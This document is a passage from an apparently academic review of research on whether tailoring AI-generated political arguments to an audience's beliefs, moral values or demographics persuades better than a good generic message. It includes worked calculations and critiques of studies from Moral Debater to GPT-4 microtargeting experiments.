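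The jobs example also shows why an argument can match almost everyone's values without any tailoring. Jansson and Strimling point to earlier research on 74 moral issues over 44 years. The gap between how well care and fairness arguments supported each side explained more than half of the variation in how fast public opinion moved. Arguments from loyalty, authority and purity explained little. This is only a correlation, but it fits their experiment, in which care and fairness arguments worked on both camps.

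### How much tailoring can add

To decide between a tailored message and a generic one, a campaigner needs to know how much further the tailored one would move people. Let t(m, x) be the effect of message m on an audience of type x. The largest possible gain from tailoring is

Gain = Eₓ[maxₘ t(m, x)] − maxₘ Eₓ[t(m, x)]

where Eₓ means the average over the whole audience and maxₘ means the highest value among the available messages. The first term is the result of picking the best message for each type of person and then averaging. For the second, the campaigner averages each message's effect over everyone and then picks the best.

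Suppose the audience consists of two groups of equal size, and there are two messages:

| Message | Effect on group 1 | Effect on group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose message A moves group 1 by 6 points and group 2 by 4, message B does the reverse, and the groups are the same size. Sending either message to everyone moves the audience by 5 points on average. Sending each group its matching message moves both groups by 6, so tailoring gains 1 point. An experiment that compared matching messages with mismatched ones would find a difference of 2 points. Many moral reframing experiments make this comparison. It is a fair test of whether matching matters, but it can exaggerate the benefit of tailoring over sending everyone a good generic message.

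The campaigner must also know who belongs to which group. Suppose the right message has an effect of 6 points, the wrong one 4 and a generic one 5. If a share e of the audience gets the wrong message, the average effect is 6(1 − e) + 4e, and the gain over the generic message is 1 − 2e. Misclassifying a quarter of people cuts the gain from 1 point to 0.5. Lee and colleagues predicted debate.org users' opinions correctly 59 per cent of the time. With the corresponding error rate of 41 per cent, the gain in this example would be 0.18 points.

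Now suppose message B moves the groups by 5 and 3 points. Message A is better for both, so the gain from matching is zero. Group 1 is still easier to persuade than group 2, but knowing who belongs to it doesn't change which message to send. The results in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* fit this pattern. On a scale from −5 to 5, people with neutral views changed by 0.51 points on average and entrenched people by 0.43, but the study found no sign that the two groups responded best to different types of argument. The balanced summaries produced the most change in both.

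Jansson and Strimling's results also show no gain from tailoring, if we take their averages at face value. Care and fairness arguments had the larger effect on both camps, so the best policy was to send them to everyone. In an audience split equally between the two camps, this would produce an average effect of about 9.1 points. Following the standard advice for moral reframing, which is to give conservatives arguments from loyalty, authority and purity, would produce about 8.5. But the sample was too small to rule out a gain from tailoring. Among conservatives, the 1.2-point advantage of care and fairness arguments has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. At the end of that range most favourable to tailoring, the average gain across the two camps would be nearly 3 points.

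Reframing can also produce a generic message. Jansson and Strimling mention a study in which progressive candidates spoke of values such as loyalty and tradition. The candidates gained support among conservatives without losing it among liberals. The reframing worked, but a candidate could give the same speech to everybody.

Finding the best generic message takes testing. Hewitt found that one campaign message may be many times as effective as another with the same purpose, and that none of the theories of persuasion he tested reliably predicted which messages would be strong. American campaigns now run their own experiments for this reason. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 of these experiments, which tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. When messages vary this much in effectiveness, comparing a tailored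 message with an untested generic one may mostly show which was better written.

### Tests of targeted advertising

Using the same data to choose messages and measure the gain from tailoring tends to overstate that gain. For example, two messages might each have an effect of 5 points in both groups, so that tailoring gains nothing. If each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the higher estimate within each group will average about 5.56. The higher of the two overall averages will be about 5.40, because averaging over both groups cancels some of the error. The researcher would on average find a gain of nearly 0.2 points that doesn't exist, and a larger one with more messages to choose from. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the messages with one set of people and testing the choice on another.

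Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, did this with video advertisements. One campaign supported the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and the other supported a universal basic income. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many advertisements or received only basic information about the policy. The researchers used the results to train a model that predicted which advertisement would work best on which people.

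In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned more than 5,000 people to a control group or to one of three advertisements: the one that had done best overall, one picked at random, or the one the model recommended for that person based on one to four personal characteristics.

Targeting by a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70 per cent more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. That is a strong result, because the best advertisement had already outperformed the other generic ones. But the effects being compared are small. If the best generic advertisement raised support by 3 points, a 70 per cent improvement would add 2.1 points. The benefit also differed substantially between the two policies, and was even smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign.

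Adding more characteristics, such as age and moral values, brought no further benefit. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works", by which he meant targeting by many characteristics. The 2021 programs for belief-based generation took stances on 48 issues as input, but these stances would add little if party membership already captures nearly all of the useful information.

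Finer targeting might do better with a text generator. The model used by Tappin and colleagues could only select from existing advertisements. If none of them suited, say, religious voters who care about the environment, identifying those voters would not help. A generator could write a message for them, but an experiment with a fixed set of videos can't show whether that message would persuade them more than the best existing one.

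A wrong guess about an audience can weaken a message's effect, and it can also do harm. The London School of Economics (LSE, 2025) described an experiment with climate messages aimed at narrow groups. Messages that the researchers predicted people would dislike reduced support for climate protection by more than well-matched messages raised it. The targeted messages worked better than a broad appeal only among people who already favoured climate protection.

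Tailoring has to be more accurate when a mismatched message pushes people the wrong way. Suppose a tailored message moves its intended group 6 points in the right direction but moves everyone else 4 points in the wrong direction, while a broad appeal moves everyone 4 points in the right direction. If everyone gets the right message, tailoring beats the broad appeal by 2 points. If a share e of people get the wrong message, the average effect of tailoring is 6 − 10e points, which is worse than the broad appeal once e exceeds 20 per cent. Few methods for guessing people's stances are that accurate.

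### Challenging the belief behind an opinion

The messages discussed so far build on the audience's existing beliefs. A persuader who knows someone's beliefs can also choose one to dispute. For example, a woman might oppose a higher minimum wage because she thinks it would destroy jobs, and also dislike welfare spending. A matching claim would be that people who work full time shouldn't need government benefits. The persuader could instead challenge her belief about jobs with evidence that earlier increases eliminated few jobs.

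The challenge contradicts something she believes, so if the case for matching is right, she should resist it. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) tests whether it can work anyway. The experiments try to explain why, in fact-checking studies, corrections reliably change what people believe but hardly affect their opinions about policies or politicians. The proposed explanation is that many corrections concern beliefs that those opinions don't depend on.

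A simple formula shows the idea:

change in opinion = w × change in belief

where w is how much the opinion depends on the belief. If two corrections each weaken a belief by 20 points, but w is 0.3 for one and 0.05 for the other, the first moves the opinion by 6 points and the second by 1 (the numbers are invented).

In the experiments, a language model drew out a strongly held opinion from each participant, along with the "focal belief" that the person described as central to it. Participants then read one of three texts, assigned at random: a factual argument against the focal belief, a factual argument against another relevant belief that the person had not mentioned, or a placebo. Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they addressed, and the effect was still there a week later. But arguments against the focal belief changed the opinion itself more, and for longer.

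This is better evidence for using a person's own reasons than most of the work on matching, because people were randomly assigned, the outcome was a change of opinion, and the comparison was with another relevant argument. The comparison was not with the best generic message, though, and how much that matters depends on how varied people's reasons are. Suppose an argument against a person's focal belief shifts their opinion by 6 points and any other argument shifts it by 1 (both figures are invented). If 70 per cent of opponents of a higher minimum wage are mainly worried about jobs, sending everyone the jobs argument produces an average shift of 4.5 points, and tailoring adds 1.5. If opponents divide evenly among four reasons, the best generic argument produces an average shift of only 2.25 points, and tailoring adds 3.75.

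A list of people's stances wouldn't be enough to write an argument that one of their beliefs is mistaken, because it leaves out their reasons. Such an argument also falls outside the 2021 task, which calls for claims that match the audience's beliefs.

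## The first test on an audience: morally framed arguments

In *The Moral Debater* (2022), Alshomary and colleagues showed generated texts to liberals and conservatives and recorded how each group judged them. They also changed most of the 2021 approach. They described audiences by moral values instead of stances and generated arguments several paragraphs long instead of single claims. They replaced the steered GPT-2 with a system built on Project Debater, an IBM program that debated a human expert live in 2019. The new system also lets the user choose which side to argue.

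In his thesis, which covers the study at length, Alshomary justifies using moral values by citing earlier research that linked them to people's judgements. There was also a prediction to work from, based on Feinberg and Willer's experiments on moral reframing, about which arguments should suit liberals and which conservatives. And unlike stances on big issues, moral values are relevant to almost any policy.

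The researchers generated the full arguments with Project Debater, which they chose because it ensured a basic level of quality. Readers of the 2021 claims might have reacted mostly to the clumsy writing. Because the new study changed so much at once, we still don't know how well stances would work with better writing. Alshomary suggests connecting the stance-based models to Project Debater to find out.

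### How the system builds an argument

An audience is again a row of digits, but now there are only five, for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Someone who values only the first two is 1 1 0 0 0. The system doesn't compose sentences from scratch like GPT-2. It finds suitable ones in news articles and arranges them:

1. It sends four queries about the topic to an index of sentences from 400 million news articles and retrieves 10,000 sentences for each. One query asks only for the topic. Two also require words that signal a cause or a sentiment, because claims often contain them. The fourth looks for evidence through words such as "survey" and "research".
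2. A classifier labels each sentence with the moral foundations it appeals to.
3. The system discards sentences with no moral foundation, and those with any foundation the audience doesn't value. A sentence about both fairness and authority is therefore useless for an audience that values only one of them.
4. Project Debater estimates how likely each remaining sentence is to contain a claim or evidence, and keeps the likeliest.
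5. It then drops material on the wrong side of the debate, removes repetition, sorts the rest by theme, and turns each theme into a paragraph.

The results are readable but stiff. All three sample arguments against globalisation begin with a statement that "the crowd raised four issues". In the one for an audience that values care and fairness, the complaint is that multinational corporations profit while indigenous people suffer. In the one for an audience that values loyalty, authority and purity, it is the loss of old traditions. Some sentences contain errors. One describes globalisation as "a hindrance toward gender inequality", which literally means that it hinders inequality.

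The moral framing depends on the classifier in step 2. The researchers had no large collection of arguments with moral labels, so they made one automatically. They started with short texts on eight topics, in which other software had already marked the aspects discussed. They then used a lexicon to connect those aspects to moral foundations. For example, "respect" and "obedience" in a debate about school uniforms would point to authority. This produced 230,000 labelled texts. Two of the researchers checked the labels on 100 of them. At least one accepted the labels on 77 texts, but both accepted them on only 44.

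They trained the classifier on these texts and tested it on 220 arguments that people had labelled by hand. Precision is the share of the classifier's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. F1 combines the two:

| Foundation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Fairness | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Loyalty | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
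| Authority | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Purity | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

The classifier's average F1 was 0.40, compared with 0.28 for both existing methods in the comparison. But precision is especially important for this system, because a wrongly labelled sentence can end up in the argument. If the classifier did equally well on news sentences, nearly four in five of its "loyalty" and "authority" labels would be wrong. One published error involved an argument that Christianity tells people to help the poor. The human annotators labelled it as care, while the classifier labelled it as authority and loyalty.

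### What the readers preferred

The researchers generated three arguments for each side of the ten most common big issues, 60 in all. The liberal framing allowed only care and fairness, and the conservative framing allowed only loyalty, authority and purity. The same system generated the uncontrolled version with no restriction on moral content.

The researchers looked for readers on the freelance marketplace Upwork, where they asked Americans with writing and editing experience to take a 17-question political quiz from the Pew Research Center. They could afford six participants for the main study and picked three "solid liberals" and three "core conservatives". Each participant read all 60 arguments in sets of three and ranked the arguments in each set by effectiveness. Each set had one argument per framing, all on the same side of the same issue. The work took about three hours and paid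 $75.

If people prefer arguments that match their values, the liberals should have ranked the liberal framing best and the conservatives the conservative framing. The table gives the mean ranks, where 1 is the best possible and random ranking would average 2:

| Readers | Liberal framing | Uncontrolled | Conservative framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 1.80 | 2.03 | 2.17 |
| Conservatives | 1.63 | 2.13 | 2.23 |
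| All | 1.72 | 2.08 | 2.20 |

The liberals preferred the liberal framing, as predicted, but the conservatives preferred it too, and by a wider margin. The conservatives put it first in half of their rankings and the conservative framing first in a quarter.

A campaigner who followed the theory would send each group the framing meant for it. The average rank would then be 2.02, halfway between the liberals' 1.80 and the conservatives' 2.23. That is only slightly better than the uncontrolled version's 2.08, and much worse than the 1.72 for sending everyone the liberal framing. Ranks don't measure how far anyone's opinion would move, but these give no support to tailoring by ideology.

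Alshomary and colleagues concluded that a focus on morals can make arguments more effective, which fits the results for the liberal framing but not the conservative one. They also thought conservatives were more susceptible to moral arguments than liberals, because conservatives ranked a morally framed argument first 75 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for liberals. But two of the three arguments in every set were morally framed, so random ranking would put one of them first 67 per cent of the time. With 60 rankings per group, neither figure is clearly different from that.

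### Arguments that opposed the reader's view

A persuader is usually more interested in people who disagree. The participants had stated their own position on each issue before reading, so the researchers could separate the arguments that supported it from those that challenged it:

| Readers | Argument | Liberal framing | Uncontrolled | Conservative framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Supports their view | 1.83 | 1.90 | 2.27 |
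| Liberals | Challenges it | 1.77 | 2.17 | 2.07 |
| Conservatives | Supports their view | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.29 |
| Conservatives | Challenges it | 1.58 | 2.22 | 2.19 |

The liberal framing ranked first in every row. Its lead over the uncontrolled version was larger when the argument challenged the reader, at 0.40 ranks for liberals and 0.64 for conservatives. However, both of these leads were significant only at the 10 per cent level.

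The researchers also saw a hint of matching in the last row, where the conservative framing did slightly better than the uncontrolled version among conservatives. The row covers 36 rankings, so the difference between 2.19 and 2.22 is about one place in one ranking. Liberals showed a larger reversal in the same direction, a total of about three places across 30 rankings, so the result is hard to read as evidence that conservatives respond to conservative values. Another problem is that 12 of the conservatives' 36 rankings concerned issues on which they had no position. The researchers counted these arguments as challenging, reasoning that an undecided reader still has something to be persuaded of.

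### Did the framing change the moral content?

Before the main study, two of the researchers read all 60 arguments and marked the passages that appealed to each moral foundation. Their figures show how well the filter had worked:

| Share of moral content | Liberal framing | Uncontrolled | Conservative framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 17% | 11% | 16% |
| Fairness | 36% | 21% | 17% |
| Loyalty | 6% | 4% | 10% |
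| Authority | 35% | 54% | 47% |
| Purity | 6% | 10% | 9% |
| Loyalty, authority and purity together | 47% | 68% | 66% |

The arguments the system built around conservative values were no more conservative than those it built without restriction. Loyalty, authority and purity made up 66 per cent of the moral content in the former and 68 per cent in the latter. The system's news sentences already contained many appeals to authority, perhaps because public debates about guns or drugs often involve laws and governments. Filtering for conservative values raised the share of loyalty, but it also raised the share of care.

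The samples on globalisation show the same problem. The argument with the conservative framing includes the point that globalisation worsens poverty, which is at least as much a matter of care or fairness. One of its main claims, that globalisation makes nation-states less important, also appears in the uncontrolled argument.

Alshomary takes the figures as support for the method because the conservative framing contained relatively more loyalty, authority and purity than the liberal framing. That difference is real, but it comes mostly from a change in the liberal framing. The study can show whether readers prefer more care and fairness than the news sentences usually contain, but it gives little evidence about whether conservatives prefer more loyalty, authority and purity, because they were never shown more of these than the uncontrolled arguments contained.

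Conservatives ranked the conservative framing 2.23 and the uncontrolled version 2.13, a difference that may come from chance or from the quality of the arguments. On a five-point scale, the two researchers had rated the conservative framing 3.8 for both relevance and how argumentative it was, and the uncontrolled version 4.1 for both.

The figures also make the conservatives' preference for the liberal framing less surprising. Its moral content was split 53 to 47 between the values associated with liberals and the other three, making it the most balanced of the three versions. Since conservatives draw on all five values, an argument that combines fairness with substantial authority could suit them better than one dominated by authority, so the result doesn't refute matching. A real test would need arguments that appeal mainly to loyalty or purity. The researchers could have obtained these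 by choosing the sentences by hand or by discarding arguments that failed the check.

### Six readers and 120 rankings

Across all participants, the liberal framing beat the uncontrolled version by 0.36 ranks (95 per cent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.57). The interval is about as wide as it would be for 120 independent rankings, but the actual rankings came from six people who gave 20 each, and someone who likes arguments about fairness will tend to favour them throughout. The interval may describe these six people's tastes fairly well, but it is far too narrow as an estimate for liberals and conservatives in general.

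The researchers measured how far the participants agreed with each other by Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking. It was 0.29 for all six, 0.35 for the liberals and 0.51 for the conservatives. They took the higher values within each camp as a sign that like-minded people agree more. However, W also tends to be higher in smaller groups. If *m* people rank at random, it averages 1/*m*, or 0.17 for six people and 0.33 for three. A standard formula removes this effect by converting W into the average correlation between two people's rankings:

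r = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

This gives 0.15 for all six, 0.27 for the conservatives and only 0.03 for the liberals. The conservatives agreed to some extent, but the liberals agreed hardly more than people ranking at random. The liberals' average of 1.80 for the liberal framing might therefore reflect one person's taste. The average would be exactly 1.80 if one liberal gave that framing an average rank of 1.4 and the other two had no preference and averaged 2.0.

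The study also did not measure the participants' moral values. The researchers selected people by ideology and assumed they held the values typical of it. Jansson and Strimling's results suggest that people's own moral scores are a better guide than their ideology. With three people in each camp, one conservative who cares unusually strongly about fairness could change the result.

### Judging an argument and being moved by it

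"Effective" meant empowering when an argument supported the reader's own side and challenging when it didn't, so a high rank doesn't show that the argument changed anyone's mind.

A follow-up questionnaire gives some idea of what the participants were looking for. Each of the six answered every question twice, once about arguments that supported their view and once about arguments that challenged it. In nine of the 12 answers, the participant said that the knowledge in an argument had mattered more than the views in it. In eight, the participant preferred arguments that would convince people with the opposite view to their own. A conservative who judged this way might have ranked an argument about fairness first because it would work on liberals. The participants were also experienced writers and editors, who may pay more attention than ordinary readers to how well an argument is built.

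Alshomary warns that people are unreliable judges of their own moral reasoning. He also acknowledges the small number of participants and says only that the findings "hint" at the importance of morals for effective arguments. He says the system is limited too, because Project Debater's index may contain little on specialised topics and a liberal can hold conservative views on particular issues.

One objection to tailoring arguments to an audience's values is that it would give each camp more of what it already believes. Alshomary and colleagues reply that they aim for agreement between opposing parties, which calls for arguments that cover the values of both sides. Their results fit this aim better than they fit tailoring. The arguments with the most even mixture of values did best with both camps, but the researchers had not set out to make them balanced and did not test whether reading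 them brought anyone closer to agreement.

### Later studies with larger language models

In the pilot study *How convincing are AI-generated moral arguments for climate action?*, Nisbett and Spaiser (2023) looked for the moral arguments on climate policy that convince the most people across the whole population, rather than arguments fitted to particular audiences. According to the University of Leeds' *AI for Climate Action*, GPT-3's messages were much more effective than messages the researchers wrote, particularly when they appealed to compassion or fairness. As in the 2022 study, the values associated with liberals had the widest appeal.

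The largest of these studies did adapt its arguments to each person. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to a short conversation with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to no conversation. Participants first filled in a questionnaire about their moral values. The researchers gave the answers to GPT-4o and told it to argue from the values that mattered most to the person. For someone who valued loyalty, it might mention transgender veterans, or parents who had stood by their transgender children.

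People who had the conversation rated their feelings towards transgender people about 4 to 5 points warmer on a 100-point scale than the control group did. They also dropped out more often, at 12.2 per cent against 1.5 per cent. The effect remained after the usual statistical corrections for dropout, but it could disappear under the most pessimistic assumptions about the people who left. A week later, the researchers could no longer find a reliable effect.

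Here too, the moral framing only partly followed the instructions. Crabtree and colleagues used a second language model to score how much each conversation emphasised each value. GPT-4o emphasised fairness most in roughly nine out of ten conversations, whatever the participant valued. It did adapt a little, giving someone with the highest possible score for authority about 0.08 more emphasis on authority, on a scale from 0 to 1, than an otherwise similar person with the lowest. It used both of a participant's two most important values in only 36 per cent of conversations, and neither in 16 per cent. The researchers suggest that equal rights may lend themselves to arguments about fairness, or that the model's safety training favours such arguments. In 2022 the arguments had leaned towards authority because of the news index.

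Because the match varied, Crabtree and colleagues could check whether closer matches went with larger effects. Adjusting for earlier feelings, ideology, engagement and how much participants valued care and fairness, those whose top two values both featured in the conversation were about 4.8 points warmer afterwards than those whose top two values were both absent. This is more direct support for matching than anything in the 2022 study, but the researchers did not assign the degree of matching at random. GPT-4o responded to what people wrote, so a participant who was already warming to the argument might have volunteered the values the model then used. Crabtree and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. They also had no group that talked to GPT-4o without a moral profile, so the experiment can't show whether a generic conversation would have worked as well.

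## Experiments that compare tailored with generic messages

The experiment on transgender rights did not compare a tailored version with a generic one, a comparison that is easier to make with single written messages. A language model can write one message with information about the reader and another without it, at the same length and in a similar style, so it is less likely that one version had a better writer.

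Generic messages are hard to outperform, though. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wrote messages without using any information about their readers. These messages typically shifted support for policies, such as a carbon tax or a ban on assault weapons, by about 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, which was about as much as messages by ordinary people did.

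### GPT-4 with demographic and political data

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) ran an early large test, reported in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. The 8,587 American participants first reported their age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. A web application passed some of these facts to GPT-4, which immediately wrote an argument of about 200 words for the participant. The argument defended one of four positions, chosen at random, on digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO or renewable energy.

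The researchers assigned 64 per cent of participants to these tailored messages and 16 per cent to generic ones, for which GPT-4 had the same aim but no information about the reader. Another 10 per cent received mismatched messages, which GPT-4 tailored to attributes the reader did not have. The remaining 10 per cent read nothing. Everyone then answered five questions about the position. The table gives the attitude change in percentage points, compared with the people who read nothing:

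| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

The averages give more weight to the issues with more precise estimates. The generic messages came out 1.37 points ahead of the tailored ones, but chance could easily explain that, because a gap at least this large would occur about 23 per cent of the time if there were no real difference (P = 0.226). The P value implies a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way, so the true gain from tailoring probably lies between −3.6 and +0.9 points, and a large average gain is unlikely.

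The results varied considerably by issue, however. Generic messages did significantly better on China and NATO. On renewable energy, no kind of message had a detectable effect, perhaps because support was already very high. On digital privacy, tailored messages did 1.65 points better. That difference could be due to chance (P = 0.171), but the data are also compatible with an advantage of as much as 4 points. Four issues are too few to identify the kinds of topics on which tailoring might work.

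Giving GPT-4 more information didn't help much either. The researchers varied the number of attributes from one to nine, and each additional attribute was associated with a nonsignificant rise of 0.13 points (P = 0.20). No single attribute worked better than the others, not even party or ideology, which are the closest of the ten to beliefs. People aged 46 or older moved more after tailored messages than younger people did. But this was one of several subgroup comparisons, and it doesn't show that older people would have moved less after a generic message.

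Hackenburg and Margetts offer three possible explanations. The most persuasive argument for a position may depend on the issue and very little on the reader. If nearly everyone finds the same argument for sanctions convincing, a writer looking for one that suits a 60-year-old Methodist electrician may overlook it. GPT-4 may also be inaccurate about what demographic groups believe. Or it may be accurate about a group's typical view but write as if every member held it, which could put off the many who don't.

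If GPT-4 failed because it had to guess people's beliefs from their demographics, giving it their actual beliefs might solve the problem. This explanation is plausible because models are poor at inferring opinions from demographics. But if the same argument works best for everyone, even a perfect record of beliefs wouldn't help. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because GPT-4 received no information about people's beliefs on anything related to the four issues.

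### What a mismatched message is for

Tailored and generic prompts differ in their instructions as well as in the information they give about the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 in the tailored condition that it specialised in microtargeting and should choose its arguments, tone and style to suit the individual. This instruction might make the writing more vivid, and readers might respond to that even if the message didn't suit them. A mismatched message controls for this because its prompt has the same instructions as the tailored one but the wrong attributes for the reader.

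The digital privacy results show why this is useful. Digital privacy was the only issue on which tailored messages beat generic ones, but mismatched messages did as well as the tailored ones. If the advantage was real, it probably came from something about the prompt, since matching the message to the reader made no difference.

The mismatched message can't replace the generic one, though, because the difference between tailored and mismatched messages has two parts:

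tailored − mismatched = (tailored − generic) + (generic − mismatched)

On NATO, messages matched to the reader beat mismatched ones by 4.66 points (P < 0.001), but they did 2.75 points worse than generic messages. Mismatched messages did 7.41 points worse than generic ones, so the advantage of matching came entirely from the harm done by a bad fit. An experiment without generic messages would have found only the 4.66-point advantage, and a campaigner who tailored messages because of it would have done worse than one who sent everybody the generic message.

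The averages across the four issues follow the same pattern, 1.71 = −1.37 + 3.08, although the 1.71 is not statistically significant (P = 0.152). The harm from mismatching is better established, since generic messages moved people about twice as far as mismatched ones (P = 0.016).

The harm from a mismatch presumably depends on how wrong it is. Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 between one and nine incorrect attributes. A message for the wrong age group may still contain an argument the reader likes, while one for the opposite political camp could be offensive. Figures for mismatched messages are therefore hard to compare across experiments.

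### The same arguments in different words

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which GPT-4 argued against the view each person had expressed at the start. One concerned immigration (1,862 participants), and the other concerned how far teachers should bring social and political views into the classroom (1,819 participants). For the tailored messages, GPT-4 received the person's age, gender, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, location, party and ideology, with instructions not to mention these details openly. Two further conditions used short conversations.

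Most of the messages and conversations shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups, and the tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than the generic ones. Willingness to vote for a candidate who shared the message's position rose by similar amounts.

A null result like this is only worth something if the experiment could have detected a gain. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of *d* points between two groups, an experiment needs about

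n = 2 × (2.8 × s / d)²

people in each group, where *s* is the standard deviation of their answers. If *s* is 25 points on a 100-point scale, detecting a difference of 1 point takes 9,800 people per group. Asking for everyone's opinion beforehand reduces this number considerably, because the researchers can then set aside most of the disagreement that existed before anyone read a message. If the first and second answers correlate at 0.9, about 1,900 people per group are enough.

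Argyle and colleagues calculated beforehand that, with just over 300 people per condition in each experiment, they could reliably detect differences of roughly 1.5 to 2 points. On top of a generic effect of 3 points, the 70 per cent gain that Tappin and colleagues found would be about 2 points, so they had a reasonable chance of detecting a similar gain. They could have missed a gain of 1 point, which would still be a third of the generic message's effect and might be useful to a campaign.

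For belief-based claims, the more serious limitation is that GPT-4 mostly used the same argument for everyone and adjusted how it was presented. The researchers had GPT-4o summarize each text's core argument in one sentence, then used embeddings to compare the full texts and the summaries for similarity. The full texts of tailored and generic messages formed separate clusters, but their summaries overlapped strongly.

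Argyle and colleagues regard this as an advantage because neither group received better arguments than the other. That is reasonable for a test of presentation, but belief-based generation is meant to choose different arguments for different audiences, as in the Trump example. In van Eemeren and Houtlosser's terms, the experiments varied the presentational devices but barely changed the topical potential. A one-sentence summary may hide some differences in the supporting reasons, so the arguments perhaps overlapped less than they seem to. Even so, these null results are weak evidence against the idea of choosing arguments by belief.

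GPT-4 had a long description of each reader and could have used other arguments, but it kept repeating the same ones, as GPT-4o did in the conversations about transgender rights.

The experiments also bear on Alshomary and colleagues' hope that audience-aware arguments could bring opposing parties together. Participants' opinions moved towards the other side's, but most conditions didn't make them more inclined to see their opponents as reasonable or worthy of respect.

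### Experiments that found an advantage

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reached a much more favourable conclusion from seven small experiments with 1,788 people in total. The experiments matched messages mainly to psychological characteristics, such as personality traits and moral values, and measured ratings and how much people said they would pay.

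In the experiments on climate action, which are the most relevant here, ChatGPT wrote five short political speeches, one for each moral foundation. The loyalty speech was about protecting the places and people one loves, and the fairness speech was about the harm climate change does to poor communities. Unlike the messages about immigration and schools, these speeches gave different reasons for the same position.

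In one experiment, 192 people read all five speeches and divided 100 points among them according to how persuasive each was. People who cared more about fairness gave more points to the fairness speech, by 0.25 standard deviations for each standard deviation of difference in how much they cared. The figures for authority and loyalty were 0.22 and 0.17. Care and purity showed no such relation.

In a stricter version, 320 people each read just one speech, about either fairness or loyalty. They rated it as more effective when it suited their political ideology, but matching had no significant effect on how much they said they would donate to the politician giving the speech. Neither experiment included a generic speech or measured whether anyone's view of climate action had changed. The experiments show that people with different values prefer different arguments, which is necessary for tailoring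 to work, but they don't show that a tailored speech would work better than a good speech written for everyone.

Only the last experiment compared tailored messages with generic ones, and it was about shopping. The researchers already knew the personalities of the 297 participants from earlier experiments. For each person, ChatGPT wrote advertisements for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike shoes that suited that person's most pronounced trait. A disorganised person, for example, read that nobody needed a schedule in Rome. When only the first advertisement each person saw was counted, the tailored one for Rome scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than the generic one, and people who saw it said they would spend $117 more on the trip. The differences for the shoes were in the same direction but not significant.

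The prompt for the generic version asked for a short advertisement for a weekend getaway to Rome. Each person saw one of five such advertisements at random, and nobody had tested which was best. A holiday also offers something different to almost everyone, from museums to nightlife, while a policy usually does the same thing whoever supports it. The result is good evidence that tailoring can improve an advertisement, but it may not carry over to political claims.

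Across all their experiments, Matz and colleagues found that 30 of 33 effects went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. They acknowledge that most of these comparisons can't separate the benefit of a good match from the harm of a bad one.

They also noticed that when they gave ChatGPT several personality traits, it wrote one sentence for each trait in turn instead of combining them into a message for one person, so they used a single trait. A model given 48 stances could go wrong in the same way.

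Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, matched political advertisements to one personality trait, openness to experience. People high in openness look for new experiences, while people low in it prefer the familiar. Software scored the openness of each advertisement's text, and the researchers calculated how far it was from the reader:

distance = |z(reader's openness) − z(advertisement's openness)|

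Here z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. If a reader is one standard deviation above average and the advertisement is one below, the distance is 2.

British participants rated the persuasiveness of ten advertisements from 1 to 5. Each extra unit of distance lowered the rating of real Facebook advertisements by 0.07 points in one experiment and 0.08 in another. When ChatGPT rewrote the advertisements for people high or low in openness, the drop was 0.03 points per unit, so the badly matched reader in the example would rate an advertisement only about 0.06 points lower than a perfectly matched reader would. For GPT-3's versions, the drop was 0.01 points per unit, which narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.057).

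Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects can matter in a close election. They estimate that removing a typical mismatch would persuade about 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. But "persuade" here means only that someone's rating of the advertisement rises above 3, the middle of the scale. To defend using ratings, they cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived persuasiveness and people's attitudes or intentions. A correlation of that size explains only about 17% of the variation (0.41² is about 0.17). This study also had no generic message, and compared only advertisements that fitted the reader more or less well.

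### The dispute about what to match

Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the climate speeches, objected to the 2024 null result in a letter to the journal. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, describe two main criticisms. The first is that GPT-4 had not tailored the messages enough. The second is that a null result was to be expected, because the experiment used simple demographic facts rather than the rich psychological characteristics that Teeny and Matz study.

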